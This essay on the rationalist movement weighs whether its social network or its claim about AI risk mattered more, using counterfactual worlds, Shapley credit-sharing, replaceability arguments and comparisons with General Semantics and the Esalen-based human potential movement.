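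The theory explains well why readers of the same blog felt they had found their own kind. It is less convincing if it implies that any flag would have done, because some flags also give people something to do. Giving up swearing leads to nothing further. The claim about AI implied that the work of programmers and mathematicians might decide the fate of humanity, so it attracted people who could act on it and gave them a task. People who resemble one another also don't necessarily help one another. Most of Alexander's readers never meet, and sharing a flag isn't enough to make them colleagues.

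Yudkowsky had his own reason for combining the practice of rationality with a cause. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!* he suspected that nobody could develop the art of rationality just by thinking about weakness of will, and that people would develop it while attempting something else, perhaps a task hard enough to break their old ways of understanding. He acknowledged that he might be wrong. If he was right, a community that pursued rationality with no outside purpose would not have become good at reasoning.

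When two causes depend on each other like this, there may be no single answer to which mattered more. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network alone would have led 10 people into AI safety and the ideas alone 20, but that together they led 100. Without the network, 80 fewer people would have entered the field, and without the ideas, 90 fewer. Those losses add up to 170, more than the 100 people who entered, so someone could truthfully credit either cause with most of the total.

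The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the credit by averaging what each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The network adds 10 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, an average of 45. The ideas add 20 or 90, an average of 55. These shares add up to 100, but they depend on a convention for sharing credit. The estimate of what would have been lost without the network is still 80.

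### The village and the mission

Members of the movement have argued for years about whether its networks mattered more than its ideas, usually because they thought something had gone wrong. The post-mortem *The Craft & The Community* measures the movement against Yudkowsky's 2009 series *The Craft and the Community*. LessWrong's guide to the series describes it as a list of action items and warnings, not a complete recipe, and the post-mortem's main complaint is that hardly anyone acted on the list.

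Its author blames the AI cause for part of this. Yudkowsky created rationalists to get help with AI, and groups tend to imitate their founders. With no other cause as enticing, AI alignment "sucked all the air out of the room". Members who wanted measurable results left for effective altruism, and those who wanted to improve themselves gave up on the community or wrote in obscure corners of it. The author notes that Yudkowsky had warned of this danger in 2009, before CFAR existed.

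The author also blames Berkeley, and gives the example of an imaginary engineer from Ohio who writes data analyses as a hobby. He moves to Berkeley to help improve the world and takes a job at Facebook, ninety minutes' drive away. Work, commuting and chores leave him only 18 free hours out of 112 waking hours each week, and he stops posting on his blog. The groups these people left lost their best members. The post-mortem quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who had watched his best friends leave one after another, and an organiser who no longer wanted to train newcomers only for them to move away.

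Game theorists have worked out why high turnover weakens a network. Suppose a person loses 1 point by doing a favour and gains 3 by receiving one, and anybody who stops returning favours gets no more of them. Returning favours is then worthwhile only if the chance of another exchange is more than one in three, which it isn't among people who expect to leave soon. This supports the author's point that moving everyone to one place can damage the network as well as concentrate it.

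The author moved with a few others to Manchester, where living costs were under £500 a month, to try again with the craft at the centre. Even a great success there would have been hard to interpret, because the founders chose both the city and the members. The author labels the essay "broad, well-developed speculation". It gives a plausible account of how the AI cause crowded out the craft, but it doesn't show that the craft would otherwise have flourished.

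In 2019 another organiser, who had moved to Berkeley from New York, named the two halves of the community the "mission" and the "village", and members still use the names. The mission is the effort to save or improve the world, and the village is the few hundred people in Berkeley who look after one another. A mission has to set standards, turn people away and stop projects that do harm, while a village should give its members a home, help them raise children and support them when they are ill. The organiser thought that much unhappiness came from judging people in both by a single scale of status, from newcomers without friends up to people who advise billionaires, so that someone who did a great deal for the village could still feel like a failure.

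Sarah Constantin had made a similar distinction in 2017, arguing that a refuge for odd people is badly suited to outward-looking projects. The organiser agreed that the two needed different leaders and rules, but didn't think the village could do without the mission. Villages used to hold together through family, land and work. The organiser had seen groups of former believers try to found churches without God, and fail because they offered nothing special and agreed on too little. The Berkeley village had formed around people who feared AI, and took much of its energy from them. It couldn't move somewhere cheaper, because the mission needed to be near Silicon Valley's money.

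Some readers thought this was the problem. One argued that a person whose friends, home and income all depend on the mission will see criticism of it as a threat to all three, and guessed that fewer than ten people in the community had enough self-knowledge to resist that reaction. Another cited the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who warned against forming coalitions around factual claims. A religious party can change its mind about economics without anyone becoming a traitor, but a member who doubts the factual claim that unites a group may lose friends and job offers.

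The most troubling consequence of the third position is that members may have reasons other than evidence to keep believing the claim about AI, if that claim brought the community together and still supports it. The claim may still be true, but outsiders should give less weight to the community's agreement on it.

### Two imagined worlds

Two imagined worlds can make the disagreement more precise. In the first, the essays exist, but only scattered individuals read them, and there are no meetups, workshops or shared houses. In the second, the same people meet and become friends, but none of them thinks AI is dangerous. In both, everyone outside the movement behaves as they really did, at least at first. The entries below are guesses based on what is known about each outcome.

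| Known outcome | Essays without the network | Network without the AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Members' reasoning | Much the same | Much the same |
| Blogs and vocabulary | Mostly remain | Mostly remain |
| CFAR | Unlikely | Small, without its main donors |
| MIRI | Smaller | Gone |
| DeepMind | Probably remains | Probably remains, perhaps later |
| OpenAI | Probably remains | Less certain |
| Effective altruism | Remains, with less work on AI | Remains, with much less work on AI |
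| Leverage and Black Lotus | Unlikely | Quite possible |
| The Zizians | Very unlikely as a group | Unlikely in the same form |

Nobody has shown that either the essays or the company of other rationalists improved people's reasoning much, so there is little reason to think people would have reasoned differently with only one of the two. In the 2023 LessWrong census, respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences made forecasts about as accurate as everyone else's.

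Raymond's youth is the closest real example of the first world. He thinks dozens of people, possibly hundreds, were on the same path in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly unaware of one another. He believes the effort made them think better, and some did well individually, but they founded nothing together. Today's scattered readers would have the internet, so more of them would act. Tallinn would still have read the essays and asked to meet their author, and Altman would still have read Nick Bostrom's book. But many people who changed careers because a friend talked them into it would have stayed where they were, and small safety organisations would have struggled to find staff. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that a church picnic and a monastery both have their uses, and a world of readers alone would have, at most, the looser kind of community he compared to a picnic.

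The harmful groups depended most on the network. Leverage and Black Lotus needed people who lived or worked together for long hours. The Zizians are a slightly harder case because one of the accused seems to have known LaSota mainly through her blog. Reading alone may be enough to lead one person astray, but the rest of the circle had met in person.

In the second world, the friendships, forecasts, shared houses and early warnings about COVID-19 could have survived. CFAR would have had to rely on fees. Leverage and Black Lotus could have arisen much as they did, because their theories were about psychology. But few people would have had a reason to leave their local groups for Berkeley, so the village might have been smaller. The founding of OpenAI would have been less certain, because Bostrom would have written his book without Yudkowsky's contribution.

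The second world is also harder to imagine consistently. Yudkowsky would probably not have written the Sequences without his worry about AI, so somebody else would have had to gather the same people for another purpose. The first world doesn't have this problem, since a writer can easily have readers who never meet.

The comparison suggests that the network had more influence than the claim about AI on how many people took part, but less on what they built. The techniques of reasoning, which the movement was supposed to be about, seem to have had less influence than either.

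### Who else would have raised the alarm

The table assumes that everyone else would have acted the same without the movement, but other people might have done the movement's work. Economists and effective altruists call this replaceability. If someone else would have taken a job and done it equally well, the person who took it made little difference by taking it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the strongest candidate for someone who took up the question of AI risk independently of the movement. His textbook with Peter Norvig, which a large share of the world's AI students have used, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" in its first edition in 1995, when Yudkowsky was a teenager. Russell had come across the movement's work by the time he began campaigning publicly in 2014, because the textbook's 2009 edition cites Yudkowsky. He opened a research centre on safe AI at Berkeley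 in 2016.

Bostrom was publishing on the dangers of superintelligence in the early 2000s and would surely have continued without LessWrong. But he was not fully independent of the movement. He and Yudkowsky had argued on the same mailing lists since the 1990s, and his institute at Oxford sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early days. His work is therefore only partial evidence that someone outside the movement would have done what it did.

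Geoffrey Hinton is the most independent of the three and the latest. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and said recent progress had convinced him that AI might surpass people much sooner than he had thought. Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. So by 2023 some of the most respected scientists in the field would have raised the alarm even without the Sequences. The movement can claim credit mostly for raising it before then.

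Those years may still matter a good deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the movement started a safety field in 2012 that gained 30 people a year, and that without the movement the same field would have started in 2015 and grown at the same rate. By 2022 the field would have 300 people instead of 210, so the movement would be responsible for 90 of the 300. Its share of the work would be larger. The field would have accumulated 1,500 person-years (half of 300 × 10) instead of 735 (half of 210 × 7), so starting three years earlier would account for about half the work. If Russell or Bostrom would have started the field in 2013 without the movement, that share falls to 19%.

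Both sides have to apply this test consistently. Defenders who say the movement can't have hastened AI much because AI was coming anyway should also ask whether safety research was coming anyway. Those who hold the movement responsible for OpenAI should accept that it may deserve similar credit for some of OpenAI's critics. Some of the movement's work was also easier to replace than the rest. Other people could have warned about AI, but it is hard to think of anyone else who would have written a Harry Potter novel about experimental method.

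### What earlier movements left behind

Two older American movements tried to improve how people think or live, and both left records long enough to judge. General Semantics more closely resembles the rationalist movement. Korzybski, a Polish engineer, published *Science and Sanity* in 1933 and founded an institute in Chicago in 1938. He wanted to train people to stop confusing words with things, a habit he blamed for much private misery and public disaster. His intensive seminars combined lectures with physical exercises. The movement had study groups, a journal and a bestseller, S. I. Hayakawa's *Language in Action* (1941).

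General semantics never became a force in public life. A literary critic complained that its followers taught that language imprisons thought, then offered techniques that miraculously freed it. Some of its ideas survived in other people's work. The psychologist Albert Ellis drew on Korzybski for a form of therapy that helped to inspire today's cognitive behavioural therapy. Science-fiction writers also used Korzybski's ideas, and one of their novels, *The World of Null-A*, excited the young Yudkowsky. Hayakawa became a United States senator, but voters knew him for facing down student protesters, not for his views on language.

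The human potential movement had more followers and looser beliefs. Two Stanford graduates, Michael Murphy and Richard Price, opened its best-known centre, the Esalen Institute, in 1962. Esalen taught that most people use only a fraction of their capacities, and offered group therapy, massage and meditation to release the rest. The historian Jessica Grogan's *Encountering America* (2013) traces the history of humanistic psychology, the academic side of the movement. The field never won the place in universities that its founders wanted, but its language and methods spread into counselling, management and self-help.

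Esalen's side effects were as odd as the rationalists'. Jeffrey Kripal, a historian of religion, describes in *Esalen* (2007) how the institute took up private diplomacy with the Soviet Union. In 1989 it sponsored Boris Yeltsin's first visit to the United States, where the full shelves of a Texas supermarket shocked him. This diplomacy came from the contacts and self-confidence of the people at Esalen and could not have been derived from a theory of human capacities, which supports the view that the networks mattered more than the ideas.

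Outsiders also tested the movement's methods more thoroughly than anyone has tested CFAR's. Around 1970 the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom and the psychologist Morton Lieberman studied about 210 Stanford students who joined encounter groups, in which strangers spoke frankly about their feelings for some thirty hours. Sixteen of them, about one in thirteen, suffered lasting psychological harm. The riskiest leaders were charismatic and pushed and confronted their members, a description that would fit the head of Black Lotus.

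General Semantics is the more useful comparison because it shared many of the rationalists' ideas about reasoning and also had a network, yet it left behind mainly books and phrases. If reasoning techniques and a network were enough, it should have achieved more. The most obvious thing it lacked was an urgent cause like AI, which favours the view that the ideas mattered more.

But the two movements differed in other ways. Raymond judged in *Eric Raymond's Shortform* that rationalists communicate with outsiders far better than the followers of General Semantics did. Yudkowsky's readers could also find one another online, lived near the world's richest industry and happened to worry about AI shortly before it began to work. Korzybski's followers had no such industry to join, and he died in 1950, decades before home computers.
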